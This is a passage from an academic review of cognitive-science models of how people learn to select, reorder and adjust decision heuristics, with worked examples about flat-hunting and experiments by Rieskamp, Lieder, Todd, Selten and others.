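where r is the payoff for a correct answer, βᵢ is the procedure's share of the agent's initial preferences, and w measures how strongly he holds those preferences. The shares add up to 1. On trial t, he uses procedure i with probability

pₜ(i) = qₜ(i) / Σ qₜ(j),

where the sum covers every procedure in his repertoire. He then adds the payoff to the expectancy of the procedure he used and leaves the others unchanged:

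qₜ₊₁(i) = qₜ(i) + payoff, if he used i on trial t.

Suppose a correct answer pays 1 and a wrong answer pays nothing. Take-the-best is right 90% of the time and weighted adding 60%, but the letting agent has no initial preference and gives each an expectancy of 10. His first few trials might go like this:

| Trial | Take-the-best | Weighted adding | Chance of take-the-best | Rule used | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
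| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50% | Take-the-best | Right |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 52% | Weighted adding | Right |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 50% | Weighted adding | Wrong |
| 4 | 11 | 11 | 50% | Take-the-best | Right |
| 5 | 12 | 11 | 52% | Take-the-best | Right |
| 6 | 13 | 11 | 54% | | |

After five trials, the agent only slightly prefers the better rule, take-the-best. He earns more each time he uses it, so its expectancy grows faster, which makes him use it more often. In the long run, the chance that he uses it tends to 100%.

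We can estimate how long this takes by ignoring luck and replacing each payoff with its average. On every trial, the expectancy of take-the-best then grows by a percentage that is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as large as the percentage for weighted adding. This gives

q(take-the-best)/10 = (q(weighted adding)/10)^1.5.

The next table shows roughly how many trials he needs for different starting values.

| Starting value of each expectancy | To use take-the-best 60% of the time | 75% | 90% |
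|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 trials | 42 | 940 |
| 10 | 47 | 420 | 9,400 |
| 100 | 470 | 4,200 | 94,000 |

Multiplying the starting values by ten makes learning take ten times as long, because each payoff is then a smaller part of the total. Learning also slows as the expectancies grow. Eventually, the agent needs about eight times as many trials to halve the chance of using the worse rule.

Unequal starting values can delay learning further. Rieskamp gives the example of someone whose initial expectancies are equivalent to 15 correct answers for one procedure and 3 for the other. The second procedure needs at least 12 successes to catch up, but at first she uses it on only one trial in six, and each success with the first widens the gap.

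Losses speed up learning. If a wrong answer costs the letting agent 1 instead of paying nothing, the average payoffs become 0.8 and 0.2, and the exponent rises from 1.5 to 4. He then reaches 75% after about 64 trials instead of 420. An expected utility maximiser would choose the more accurate rule under either payment scheme, but the model implies that people will learn much faster under the one with losses.

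When both rules recommend the same flat, an observer can't tell which one the letting agent used. Rieskamp therefore divides the payoff between them in proportion to the chance of using each. If the expectancies are 12 and 8 and the answer is right, they become 12.6 and 8.4, so the chances stay at 60% and 40%. Such trials don't help the agent choose between the rules, but they raise the total of the expectancies, which slows later learning.

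The model also allows for mistakes in applying a rule. If the agent uses take-the-best 75% of the time and misapplies either rule 5% of the time, then when the rules disagree, he picks the flat that take-the-best recommends with probability 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5%. Rieskamp warns that nobody observes the procedures people use. When he writes that a person selected a rule, he means that the rule fits her choices or the way she looked up information.

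### Learning from recent payoffs

In *On Adaptation, Maximization, and Reinforcement Learning Among Cognitive Strategies*, Erev and Barron (2005) proposed a model called RELACS, after the last five words of the title. They study people who repeatedly choose between two options and see the payoff immediately. These people have no criteria to combine, so they can't use take-the-best or weighted adding. Their strategies are ways of responding to past payoffs, such as picking the option that has paid best recently.

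RELACS also has a different learning rule. Lieder and Griffiths, in *When to use which heuristic*, use a simplified version in which the agent keeps an average payoff W for each procedure and gives recent payoffs more weight. After using procedure k and receiving payoff rₜ, he updates its average to

Wₜ₊₁(k) = αrₜ + (1 − α)Wₜ(k).

The other averages stay the same. He uses procedure k with probability proportional to exp(λWₜ(k)/Vₜ), where Vₜ is his estimate of how much payoffs vary. The learning rate α determines how quickly old payoffs lose their influence, and λ determines how strongly he responds to differences between the averages.

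If the letting agent uses this learning rule to choose between his original two procedures, the averages end up fluctuating around 0.9 and 0.6. With λ/V = 5, he uses take-the-best about 82% of the time. More practice won't bring this to 100%, because the averages stop growing, unlike the sums in strategy selection learning. Doubling V lowers the figure to about 68%. This matches an effect Erev and Barron set out to explain, that more variable payoffs seem to push people towards choosing at random.

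The two models differ most when the environment changes. Suppose the letting agent has followed strategy selection learning for 420 trials, and his expectancies are 270 for take-the-best and 90 for weighted adding. The market then changes so that take-the-best is right 60% of the time and weighted adding 90%. On average, he needs about 6,200 more trials before he is equally likely to use either rule. Under RELACS, with a learning rate of 0.1 and λ/V = 5, he needs about 15.

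An agent who never forgets past results is slow to notice a change, while one who forgets them quickly may abandon a good rule after a few unlucky trials. Rieskamp uses the inertia in strategy selection learning to explain why people in one experiment adapted slowly to a new environment.

### The best rule on average

In both models, the agent keeps only one number for each procedure, as Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues point out in *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*. The agent can therefore learn which procedure works best on average, but not which one suits the current problem.

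Suppose half of the letting agent's problems are noncompensatory and only take-the-best gets them right, while the other half are compensatory and only weighted adding gets them right. Each rule is then right half the time, so comparing their average payoffs doesn't help him choose between them. He would always be right if he could tell the two kinds of problem apart and used the matching rule for each.

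Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), simulated 11 environments of this kind, ranging from entirely noncompensatory to entirely compensatory. When the two types were evenly mixed, agents that used strategy selection learning or RELACS did no better than chance, while agents that considered each problem's features stayed above 60%.

Lieder and Griffiths accept that the simpler models would work if the agent had separate expectancies for each type of problem and someone sorted the problems in advance. But problems rarely come with labels, and recognising the type may require several features at once. SCADS, a model of children's arithmetic that Shrager and Siegler published in 1998, does associate procedures with types of problem, but the agent must already know the types. SCADS also multiplies each of these associations by the procedure's overall association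 with success, and in the simulations of mixed environments this overall record interfered with the choice for each type.

### Predicting accuracy and time

Lieder and Griffiths instead propose that the agent learns to predict how well each procedure will do on a particular problem. They build on *rational metareasoning*, an approach from artificial intelligence research to deciding which computations are worth carrying out. The value of using procedure s is

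VOC(s, problem) = E(U | s, problem) − c × E(T | s, problem).

VOC stands for *value of computation*. U is the utility of the resulting decision, T is the time the procedure takes, and c is what a unit of time is worth. E is the average the agent expects. The agent estimates c from how much he has been earning per unit of time, since a slow procedure uses time he could spend on other problems.

Suppose the letting agent notices the gap in validity between the best criterion favouring one flat and the best criterion favouring the other. He uses past problems to make the predictions in this table. A correct answer scores 1, and each second he takes subtracts 0.01.

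| Gap | Rule | Predicted accuracy | Predicted time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Take-the-best | 85% | 4 seconds | 0.81 |
| Large | Weighted adding | 88% | 12 seconds | 0.76 |
| Small | Take-the-best | 60% | 4 seconds | 0.56 |
| Small | Weighted adding | 88% | 12 seconds | 0.76 |

He uses take-the-best when the gap is large and weighted adding when it is small. If the penalty per second were only 0.002, the three extra percentage points of accuracy would outweigh the extra time, and he would use weighted adding in both cases.

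To make such predictions, he multiplies each feature of the problem by a weight and adds up the results:

E(T | s, problem) = Σ vₖ(s) × fₖ(problem).

Here fₖ is the k-th feature, and vₖ(s) is its weight for procedure s. He predicts numerical payoffs in the same way, with a separate set of weights. If answers are either right or wrong, he converts the sum x into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Each time he uses a procedure, he compares the outcome with the prediction and adjusts the weights. What he learns from one problem therefore applies to new problems with similar features.

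If he always used the procedure that looked best so far, he might never discover that another was better. Lieder and Griffiths use *Thompson sampling* to avoid this. He draws a random value for each procedure from the range that his experience makes plausible, then uses the procedure with the highest value. Suppose take-the-best has been right in 70 of 100 trials and weighted adding in one of two. Because he knows little about weighted adding, its values vary widely, and it gets the higher one about a fifth of the time. As he learns more, the values vary less and he experiments less.

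The best way to assign procedures to problems is the one with the highest average value of computation. Finding it would mean maximising over policies, as described earlier. The agent only approximates it, since he makes predictions from limited experience using a simple formula.

### An example with sorting

Lieder and colleagues looked for a task on which the models would make clearly different predictions, and chose sorting lists of numbers. The agent can use two procedures:

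- *Cocktail sort* sweeps back and forth along the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order.
- *Merge sort* combines single numbers into sorted pairs, pairs into sorted fours, and so on.

If a list of 64 numbers is in reverse order, every pair is in the wrong order, so cocktail sort needs 2,016 swaps, while merge sort needs at most 321 comparisons. But if only one number is out of place, cocktail sort needs at most 63 swaps and a few sweeps, while merge sort still has to build up the whole list. Each comparison also took people about 1.1 seconds in merge sort, against 0.2 seconds in cocktail sort. People should therefore use merge sort for long lists in nearly reverse order, and cocktail sort for lists that are short or nearly sorted.

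In the experiment, people first practised both procedures on 11 lists of up to 32 numbers, then chose a procedure for new lists, some twice as long. Cocktail sort was faster for most of the practice lists, so someone who learns only average performance will tend to prefer it for every new list, including the long reversed ones, for which it is much slower. Someone who has learned how length and order affect sorting time can predict that it will be slower for those lists, even without having sorted a list that long. In simulations, about 70% of the agents that used rational metareasoning chose each procedure more often for the kind of list on which it was faster, and most of the human participants did too.

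### How much does choosing a rule cost?

Sorting suits the model well, since a glance at a list shows roughly how long it is and whether it is nearly in order. Choosing between take-the-best and weighted adding is harder. Lieder and Griffiths use three features for it:

- the validity of the best criterion on which the options differ
- the gap in validity between the best criterion for one option and the best criterion for the other
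- the difference between the numbers of criteria that favour each option

For flats X and Y, the three features are 0.90, 0.15 and 1. If the balcony and the lift each have a validity of 80%, the gap falls from 0.15 to 0.10 and the other two stay the same. The letting agent could therefore learn to use weighted adding when the gap is small.

However, he can't calculate the gap or count the criteria on each side until he knows which flat each criterion favours, and by then he has all the information that weighted adding requires. Take-the-best can still save him some arithmetic, but he loses much of its appeal, which is having to search for less information. The priority heuristic had a similar problem when people first had to estimate expected values to decide whether to use it.

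Take-the-best may not even save arithmetic. In Lieder and Griffiths's count of mental steps, someone who uses it must first read and compare the validities to find the highest. With five criteria that all distinguish the options, he needs 13 to 17 steps in total, depending on the order in which he reads the validities, while weighted adding takes 16. Take-the-best is much quicker only if he already knows the order of the criteria, because he can then compare the flats on the first one and choose. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, also question the assumption that compensatory rules require more mental effort. If these rules don't, the time term gives the agent little reason to prefer take-the-best, and he should choose between the rules mainly by accuracy.

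### Learning rules in games

In a game, the best procedure also depends on which procedures the other players use. The economist Dale Stahl developed a theory of *rule learning* for such situations, including a model for symmetric games published in 2000. Rieskamp considers an earlier version, from 1996, closely related to strategy selection learning.

Suppose each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to half the average wins. If the average was 40 last time, a player who expects it to stay the same names 20. One who expects everybody else to reason this way names 10, and one who reasons one step further names 5. Each depth of reasoning is a rule that a player can use in every round.

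In Stahl's model, each rule has a propensity w, which changes according to

wₜ₊₁(rule) = β₀wₜ(rule) + β₁gₜ(rule).

Here β₀ sets how much of the old propensity remains, β₁ sets how strongly the player responds to new results, and g is what the rule would have earned against the other players' recent choices. The player uses each rule with a probability proportional to eʷ.

The player therefore updates every rule, including those she did not use. If she names 20 and the average is 24, the target is 12, and she can see that the deeper rule's choice of 10 would have been closer. In strategy selection learning, she would have to try the deeper rule before its expectancy could rise. But Stahl's method requires her to work out what each unused rule would have recommended, which gets harder as the repertoire grows.

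There may also be no fixed best rule for her to learn. If all the others learn to name 10, the target falls to 5 and reasoning one step deeper wins. A rule can lose its advantage because it has become popular, so a player who relies on a long record of past success may always be using a rule that no longer wins.

### What the models leave unexplained

All these models need a payoff. The letting agent gets one, because he finds out which flat went first, but the tenant who cares about rent, size and commute never finds out which flat was the right choice. She could use her overall satisfaction after a year as the payoff, but that judgement already combines her criteria, and the models do not explain how she combines them. She also can't tell how satisfied she would have been elsewhere, and she may move too rarely to learn much.

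Lieder and Griffiths let the agent learn which features help to predict time and accuracy, but they chose the candidate features themselves. An agent who never checks whether a list of numbers is nearly sorted cannot learn that this matters. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that a neural network could learn useful features from its own prediction errors, but their model does not include this.

The largest gap in strategy selection learning is that it only explains how people choose among rules already in their repertoire. Suppose the letting agent knows two rules, which are right 60% and 55% of the time. He will come to rely on the first, even if a rule he has never thought of would be right 95% of the time. The researcher also has to guess which rules are in the repertoire. If people use a third rule that the model omits, the researcher will mistake their choices for a mixture of the two it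 includes.

Lieder and Griffiths simulate children learning to add small numbers. At first, the simulated children can only recall an answer from memory or count out both numbers and then the total on their fingers. Real children later discover quicker methods, such as starting from the larger number and counting up. Lieder and Griffiths add two such methods by hand, after 90 and 95 problems, because an earlier study found that children took about that long to discover them. The model then explains how the children come to use the new methods more often and when they use each one, but not how a child first thinks of them.

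## How can experience change the criteria, their order and their thresholds?

An agent can alter a rule it already uses instead of inventing a new one. It can reorder the criteria in a lexicographic rule, change the weights in a weighted sum, or move the cut-off in shortlisting. If it makes such adjustments after each success or failure, it can end up with a rule that nobody gave it.

### Learning the order

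Take-the-best orders criteria by validity, which is how often a criterion is right when it *discriminates*, or favours one of the options. A criterion can therefore be very valid but rarely useful. Suppose a letting agent looks at 100 pairs of flats. The station criterion discriminates in ten of them and is right in nine, so its validity is 90%. The balcony criterion discriminates in 60 and is right in 45, so its validity is 75%. If he could use just one criterion and had to guess whenever it didn't discriminate, he would expect 54 right answers with the station and 65 with the balcony.

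Finding all the validities is also a lot of work. Todd and Dieckmann (2004), in *Heuristics for Ordering Cue Search in Decision Making*, point out that this could undermine the advantage of such a simple rule. One of their data sets has 83 German cities and nine criteria for guessing which of two cities is larger. There are 3,403 pairs, so computing the validities takes 30,627 checks, and the agent has to know every city in advance.

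They therefore study agents who begin with the criteria in a random order and revise that order after each decision, once they find out whether the answer was right. Computer scientists had already studied the similar problem of how to keep a list of records in a convenient order when nobody knows which records people will ask for most.

Suppose our letting agent currently uses the order balcony, station, lift and has this record:

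| Criterion | Right | Wrong | Validity so far | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balcony | 12 | 4 | 75% | 8 |
| Station | 8 | 3 | 73% | 5 |
| Lift | 5 | 2 | 71% | 3 |

He now compares two flats, only one of which has a balcony. He predicts that the flat with the balcony will go first, and he is wrong. The balcony's validity drops to 12/17, or just under 71%, and its tally of right minus wrong answers drops to 7. The order of the criteria then depends on his updating rule.

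| Updating rule | What he does after each decision | New order |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Sorts all the criteria by validity so far | Station, lift, balcony |
| Tally | Sorts all the criteria by right minus wrong answers | Balcony, station, lift |
| Simple swap | Moves the deciding criterion up one place if it was right and down one if it was wrong | Station, balcony, lift |
| Tally swap | Does the same, but only if the tallies of the two neighbours don't speak against it | Balcony, station, lift |
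| Take the last | Moves the deciding criterion to the front, right or wrong | Balcony, station, lift |

One mistake moves the balcony from first to last under the validity rule but makes no difference under the tally rule. Among the rules that respond to mistakes, the simple swap needs the least memory because he only has to remember the current order.

Todd and Dieckmann simulated these rules on the German cities. They ran each rule 10,000 times, with 100 decisions in each run, then tested the resulting order on all the pairs. They also tried a version of take the last that moves a criterion only when it was right, and a *delta rule*, which sorts the criteria by weights that the agent learns from its errors.

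| Order | Accuracy | Criteria looked up per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 70% | 3.34 |
| Take the last | 69.9% | 2.83 |
| Take the last, if right | 70.2% | 2.87 |
| Simple swap | 71.4% | 3.13 |
| Tally swap | 71.9% | 3.04 |
| Tally | 72.1% | 3.01 |
| Validity, learned | 72.4% | 3.21 |
| Delta rule | 72.5% | 3.20 |
| True validity order | 74.2% | 4.23 |

The best of all 362,880 possible orders reaches 75.8%, and the worst 62%. After 100 decisions, the most successful rule had closed a little under half the gap between a random order and the best one. The simple swap did almost as well with far less record-keeping. These differences are only a few percentage points, though, so these cities are a poor test of whether order matters much.

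Even ordering the criteria by true validity does worse than 7,421 other orders. As with the garden and the lift, a later criterion only decides the pairs that the earlier ones left undecided.

The learned orders hardly resembled the validity order. Even for agents who sorted by validity, the correlation between the two orders was only 0.12 after 100 decisions. In the German data, the most valid criteria tend to discriminate least often. If such a criterion starts near the bottom, the agent usually makes its choice using the criteria above it. Because the agent learns only about the criteria it uses, it gets few chances to learn how valid the lower one is.

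With enough experience, the validity rule becomes as accurate as the true validity order, as Todd and Dieckmann showed by running it for 10,000 decisions. It learned faster on a second data set, about the life expectancy of mammals, where the more valid criteria also discriminate between options more often. After 100 decisions on that data set, its accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 78.2% for the true order and 71.6% for a random order.

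*Simple heuristics from the adaptive toolbox* describes two experiments on whether people learn a criterion's validity, how often it discriminates, and how often it leads to a correct choice overall. People's ratings of the criteria showed some appropriate learning. Todd and Dieckmann mention experiments of their own in which the tally swap rule best described how people ordered criteria. This is plausible because people are good at remembering how often something has happened, and the rule requires no division.

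### Learning the weights

An agent who adds up scores has to learn how much each criterion should count. Hoffmann, von Helversen and Rieskamp (2019), in *Testing learning mechanisms of rule-based judgment*, compare several models of how people do this when they get feedback. In each model, a person multiplies every criterion's value x by a weight w and adds up the results to reach a judgement ĵ. She then learns the correct answer y and changes each weight by

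Δw = λ × x × (y − ĵ),

where the learning rate λ determines how strongly she reacts. This is the delta rule again, also known as the *least mean squares* rule.

In their experiment, people saw cartoon figures and judged how many small animals each had caught, on a scale from 0 to 50. The figures differed in the size of their ears and nose and in their numbers of hairs and stripes, each with a value from 0 to 5. Suppose the correct weights are 4 for ears, 3 for nose, 2 for hairs and 1 for stripes, and a participant starts with a weight of 2 for each, ignoring the constant that the models also include. For a figure with ears of 5, a nose of 3, no hairs and one stripe, she answers 18, but the correct answer is 30.

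With λ = 0.02, the weight for ears rises by 0.02 × 5 × 12 = 1.2. The weight for the nose rises by 0.72 and the weight for stripes by 0.24, while the weight for hairs stays the same. Her new weights are 3.2 for ears, 2.72 for the nose, 2 for hairs and 2.24 for stripes. She would now judge the same figure at 26.4, which is much closer. However, the weight for stripes has moved further from its correct value of 1. The rule adjusts the weight of every feature that was present, so it takes many figures to work out which weights caused the error.

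Given enough feedback and a suitable learning rate, the delta rule finds the right weights in a task like this. Unlike the rule, people in earlier studies often took longer to adapt after a change than they had taken to learn the original task, and they sometimes seemed to treat a criterion as less important when a better one was present. Hoffmann and colleagues tried to explain these differences by adding three mechanisms to the rule, one at a time.

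- With *decay*, each change is divided by t^δ, where t is the number of the trial and δ is above 0. If δ is 0.5, a mistake on trial 100 has a tenth of the effect it would have had on trial 1.
- With a *capacity limit*, the sizes of the weights can't add up to more than some number r. If they do, all of them shrink by the same amount until they fit.
- With *attention*, every criterion has its own learning rate, which goes up when its weight has recently been moving in a consistent direction.

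Suppose our participant's capacity limit is 8. Her new weights add up to 10.16, so each one loses 0.54. The weight for hairs falls from 2 to 1.46, even though the figure had no hairs and she learned nothing about them from it. She can also never learn all the correct weights, because they add up to 10.

The limit can also reduce a criterion's weight to zero. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a case with a limit of 1 and updated weights of 2, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. After the correction, the first weight is 1 and the others are 0. Learning has changed a compensatory rule that weighed four criteria into a rule that uses only one.

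The researchers changed the task halfway through to tell the models apart. For the first 200 trials, the correct weights were 4, 3, 2 and 1. Then the two most important features became worthless, and the other two got weights of 4 and 6. The 51 participants knew that something might change but not when. Their typical error fell from 9.1 to 6.2 over the first half, jumped to 10.6 after the change, and fell to 7.4 by the end. Some people adapted quickly, while others never improved.

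| Model | Fits best over all 400 trials | Predicts the second half best |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity limit | 66.7% of people | 45.1% |
| Decay | 25.5% | 15.7% |
| Attention | 5.9% | 13.7% |
| Plain delta rule | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| No learning | – | 15.7% |

For the last column, the researchers estimated each model from the first 200 trials only and then let it keep learning. The model with the capacity limit still did best on this harder test. But for almost one person in six, assuming no learning and predicting the same average judgement every time worked better. The capacity model also overestimated how quickly people notice that the features have changed.

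The capacity limit also has a serious rival outside this family, a Bayesian model in which the person keeps a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single one. The Bayesian model fitted the whole experiment better than the capacity limit did and predicted the second half about equally well. So the experiment gives good evidence against the plain delta rule, but weaker evidence for a limited capacity in particular.

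All this learning depends on feedback that gives the correct answer, and the tenant never gets any. Her weights describe what she cares about, so feedback of this kind can't correct them.

### Satisficing with a moving threshold

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argues that people generally have no set of weights for comparing different kinds of pay-off. His example is someone choosing between jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige. He suggests that instead of weighting these criteria, she sets an *aspiration level* for each, the lowest value she finds satisfactory, and takes the first job she finds that reaches all of them.

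Experience raises aspiration levels when satisfactory options are easy to find and lowers them when they are hard to find. Simon calls this principle vague, but it solves a problem with fixed thresholds. An agent would search forever if its thresholds were too high, and would be unable to tell many acceptable options apart if they were too low.

Suppose the tenant wants a rent of at most 950, at least 45 square metres and a commute of at most 35 minutes. Flat A is too small, B is too expensive and too far away, and C is too expensive. She has to give something up, and it makes all the difference what:

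- If she accepts 40 square metres, A is satisfactory.
- If she accepts a rent of 960 and a commute of 40 minutes, B is.
- If she accepts a rent of 1,020, C is.

She can instead keep her standards and look for more flats. Simon expects more persistent agents to widen the search and others to lower their aspirations.

A tenant who has just seen several good flats may turn down one that she would have taken after a week of bad ones. When her threshold moves in this way, she can choose differently from the same set of flats, so a single ranking may no longer reproduce her choices, even if she always views the flats in the same order.

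Whether a rational searcher lowers her standards during a long search depends on what she knows. Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, describe a shopper looking for a television. Prices average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, each further visit takes time worth 15 to her, and she can always go back to an earlier shop. The best policy is to stop as soon as she finds a price of 789 or less, because at 789 another visit would save her 15 on average, which only covers her time. This threshold stays the same however many shops she visits, because she already knows the distribution of prices and learns nothing new about it from a run of expensive shops.

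Simon's searchers don't know the distribution of offers they will get. In an appendix, he works out the best acceptance price for someone selling a house, which on any day equals the price she can expect to get if she doesn't sell that day. To calculate it, she needs to know the chances of every offer on every later day. If she doesn't know them, she can instead start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as she sees what people offer.

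How well an aspiration level works depends on how the decision-maker adjusts it. In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler study agents that decide by recalling similar past cases. They show that when the same problem keeps coming back, an agent will learn to choose optimally if its aspiration level moves towards the best average result so far and either starts high or is occasionally raised. Without the high start or occasional increases, the agent could settle for a mediocre option and never try the others.

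### Aspiration adaptation theory

Simon's principle doesn't specify *which* standard the tenant should lower, and her choice depended entirely on this. The economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten filled this gap in 1962 with *aspiration adaptation theory*, which Selten set out more formally in 1998. In this theory, an agent has several goals and no rate at which to trade one for another. Instead of weights, the agent has an *urgency order*, which determines the goal to raise next, and a *retreat variable*, the goal to lower when the current aspirations are out of reach.

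Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, illustrates the theory with a firm that cares about profit and market share. Each goal has a scale with a few steps. The firm doesn't know at the start which combinations are feasible, but it can check any particular one. Suppose the truth is this:

| Market share | Highest feasible profit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30,000 |
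| 20% | 30,000 |
| 30% | 20,000 |
| 40% | 10,000 |

The owner starts with aspirations of 10,000 and 10%, and profit is more urgent to her.

1. She raises profit to 20,000 and then to 30,000. Both are feasible.
2. She tries 40,000, which isn't, so she turns to market share and raises it to 20%. This is feasible.
3. From 30,000 and 20%, she can raise neither goal. She stops and carries out the plan.

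If market share were more urgent, she would raise it to 40% and have a profit of 10,000. In both cases she stops where no single step up is possible. She never asks whether 20,000 more in profit is worth 20 points of market share, though an observer who saw only the outcome might conclude that she had.

The next year, costs rise and a profit of 30,000 becomes impossible. She first lowers her market share target to 10%, but this doesn't help. She can't lower it further, so she lowers her profit target to 20,000, which is feasible. She can't raise the profit target again, but she can raise the market share target, to 20% and then 30%. She ends up with a larger market share than before the bad year because she never looked for the smallest change to her old plan.

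For a long time there was little evidence about whether people behave like this. Rosenfeld and Kraus quote Selten's view from 1998 that the theory was a starting point, which experiments would probably have to modify. Selten later ran such experiments with Pittnauer and Hohnisch. In one, reported in *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited* (2012), 63 people ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods. The participants knew which variables affected which, but not by how much. They could choose their own goals, set an aspiration level for each, and ask the computer whether it was feasible.

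The theory predicts that if someone's aspirations are feasible and she can improve on them, she will raise exactly one. If they aren't feasible, she will lower exactly one. If they are feasible but she can't improve on them, she will go ahead. These predictions mostly held, even after Selten corrected for how often a random change would have fitted them. Participants also pursued more than one goal in 92% of periods, although they earned money only for total profit.

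These results support the steps the theory describes, but they don't yet show that people follow them in ordinary life. The software prompted participants for aspiration levels and correctly reported whether those levels were feasible. Most firms can't get such reliable answers from their own departments. Participants could depart from the theory, but the set-up made it easy to follow.

Selten's second experiment compared people who set goals with people who didn't. Participants ran a financial institution that would almost certainly face a severe crisis at some point. One group set aspirations for variables such as the worst default rate they could survive, while the other chose investments directly. The group without explicit goals took more and more risk as calm periods passed. They had learned from experience, but calm periods give no information about how bad a crisis will be. The group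 with explicit goals kept its risk steadier, perhaps because writing down a default rate to survive made people notice that nothing had happened to change it.

### Reinforcing steps of thought

So far the agent has adjusted parts of a rule but kept its general form. *Metacognitive reinforcement learning* is an attempt to explain how people acquire new procedures. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring rewards. Here the actions are steps of thinking, such as considering one more consequence of a plan, or ending deliberation and acting on the current plan. Strategy selection learning reinforces a whole procedure after a success, while this model reinforces the separate steps, so the agent can combine them in ways that nobody listed beforehand.

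*Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* (He and Lieder, 2025) uses a model that describes each possible step by about 60 features, each with a weight. The weights add up to a value for the step, and the agent takes steps with higher values more often. After each problem, the weights change to make rewarded steps more likely.

In the simplest case, every step has a weight of its own. Suppose the tenant can start by thinking about either the commute or the size of a flat. Both weights are 0, so each has a 50% chance. She thinks about the commute, and after subtracting the effort, this earns her a reward of 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight for the commute rises by

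0.1 × 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2,

and the weight for size falls by the same amount. The chance of a step is proportional to e^w, so next time she starts with the commute about 60% of the time. If the thought had been useless and had only cost her 1, the chance would have fallen to about 48%.

He and Lieder used data from one of their earlier experiments, in which people solved 120 planning problems. The same strategy suited every problem, but participants didn't already have it. They used it less than 1% of the time on the first problem and 29% of the time by the end, so many had discovered it. The basic model could also discover the strategy, but more slowly than people did.

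The 2025 study asks whether the model lacked something that people have. He and Lieder tried three additions, alone and in every combination, which gave eight versions:

- *Pseudo-rewards* let the agent reward itself for learning something useful. If the tenant was going to take a flat worth 3 to her and then realises that another is worth 5, the thought earns 2 at once, before she has signed anything.
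- *Subjective effort* lets people differ in how unpleasant, or even pleasant, they find thinking.
- *Termination deliberation* has the agent work out, after each step, what it would get by stopping now. Otherwise it learns the value of stopping from experience, like the value of any other step.

They fitted each version to the clicks that each of around 350 people had made to gather information. For about 70% of people, at least one version with an addition fitted better than the basic model, but no single addition suited most of them. The best-fitting version included subjective effort for 35% of people, pseudo-rewards for 30% and termination deliberation for 9%.

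| Best model includes | Average score, with and without | Clicks per problem, with and without |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-rewards | −2.99, −4.69 | 1.87, 1.25 |
| Subjective effort | −2.97, −4.81 | 1.87, 1.22 |
| Termination deliberation | −7.79, −2.48 | 0.43, 1.70 |

The best strategy takes 1.67 clicks on average. People in the termination group often stopped without looking at anything, and they did worst. Asking "what would I get if I stopped now?" seems to be a bad habit for someone who doesn't yet know what more thinking could bring.

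He and Lieder report all these differences as highly significant, but gaps of two to five points are small when the scores have standard deviations of about 34. The test statistics are far too large for a comparison of 350 people. The tests seem to have counted every problem as a separate observation, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Because the groups come from fitting models to what people did, the study can't show that a mechanism caused anyone to plan better.

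None of the eight versions of the model discovered the strategy as fast as people did, even when He and Lieder compared each version only with the people it described best, so the model still lacks whatever makes people faster.

### Can a new criterion appear?

If the tenant has never thought about noise and moves into a flat above a bar, none of the models here explains how noise becomes one of her criteria. Todd and Dieckmann's rules only reorder the criteria she already has. In the models that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, a criterion can start with a weight of 0 and gain importance, so they could describe someone who had always noticed the noise but ignored it, but not someone who had never noticed it.

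Simon allows experience to change what an agent wants, since people don't know how well they like cheese until they have eaten some. But he leaves this out of his formal model, where a failed search produces new alternatives but no new criteria for comparing them. Unlike the models in the previous section, metacognitive reinforcement learning can build a procedure that was not in anyone's repertoire, but it can only use features that the researchers specified.

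Participants in the monopoly experiment added criteria. They picked their goals from a list that included profit, quality, brand awareness and unit cost, and could combine several into a new one or change their choices in any period. Selten and colleagues found that participants who more often chose goals that fitted the way the market worked tended to earn more. The most successful participant covered profit, quality and brand awareness in every period and made over 94% of the highest possible profit. But aspiration adaptation theory takes the goals as given. It describes how that participant would have raised and lowered the three aspirations, but doesn't explain how people work out that brand awareness is worth watching.

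## Do people change their decision procedures with experience?

Rieskamp and Otto tested strategy selection learning by having people choose between two investments 168 times. As Lieder and Griffiths describe the experiment, five yes-or-no criteria described each investment, and participants knew how valid each criterion was. After each choice, they found out whether they had been right. One group faced only noncompensatory problems, which suit take-the-best, and the other faced only compensatory problems, which suit weighted adding.

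In Lieder and Griffiths's reconstruction of the payoffs, the procedure that suited the environment won 92% of the time and the other one 58%. Each choice won or lost 15 cents, so the better procedure earned an average of 12.6 cents per choice and the worse one 2.4 cents.

People tended to start with weighted adding. On problems where weighted adding and take-the-best led to different choices, the noncompensatory group chose the take-the-best option more and more often, and the compensatory group chose it less and less. The groups probably moved in opposite directions because the feedback rewarded different choices in each group. Practice or boredom can't explain that difference. People may have learned which procedure to use, or they may have kept adding up scores and changed the weight they gave the best criterion.

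### Learning a procedure or learning the criteria

Rieskamp found a similar shift when he reanalysed an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks (2003), *Empirical tests of a fast-and-frugal heuristic*. Twenty-four people each predicted 180 times which of two shares would do better. They could look up six yes-or-no criteria at 1 penny each, and a correct answer paid 7 pence. Guessing without looking anything up earned 3.5 pence per prediction on average, while buying all six criteria left at most 1 penny.

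Anyone who did this arithmetic beforehand would have bought very little from the start. But when Rieskamp fitted strategy selection learning to each person's choices, he estimated that 14 of the 24 people initially preferred weighted adding. By the end, take-the-best described the choices better on average. Newell and colleagues, who looked only at the last 60 choices, judged that 11 people were using take-the-best and nine were weighing several criteria. The other four seemed to choose at random.

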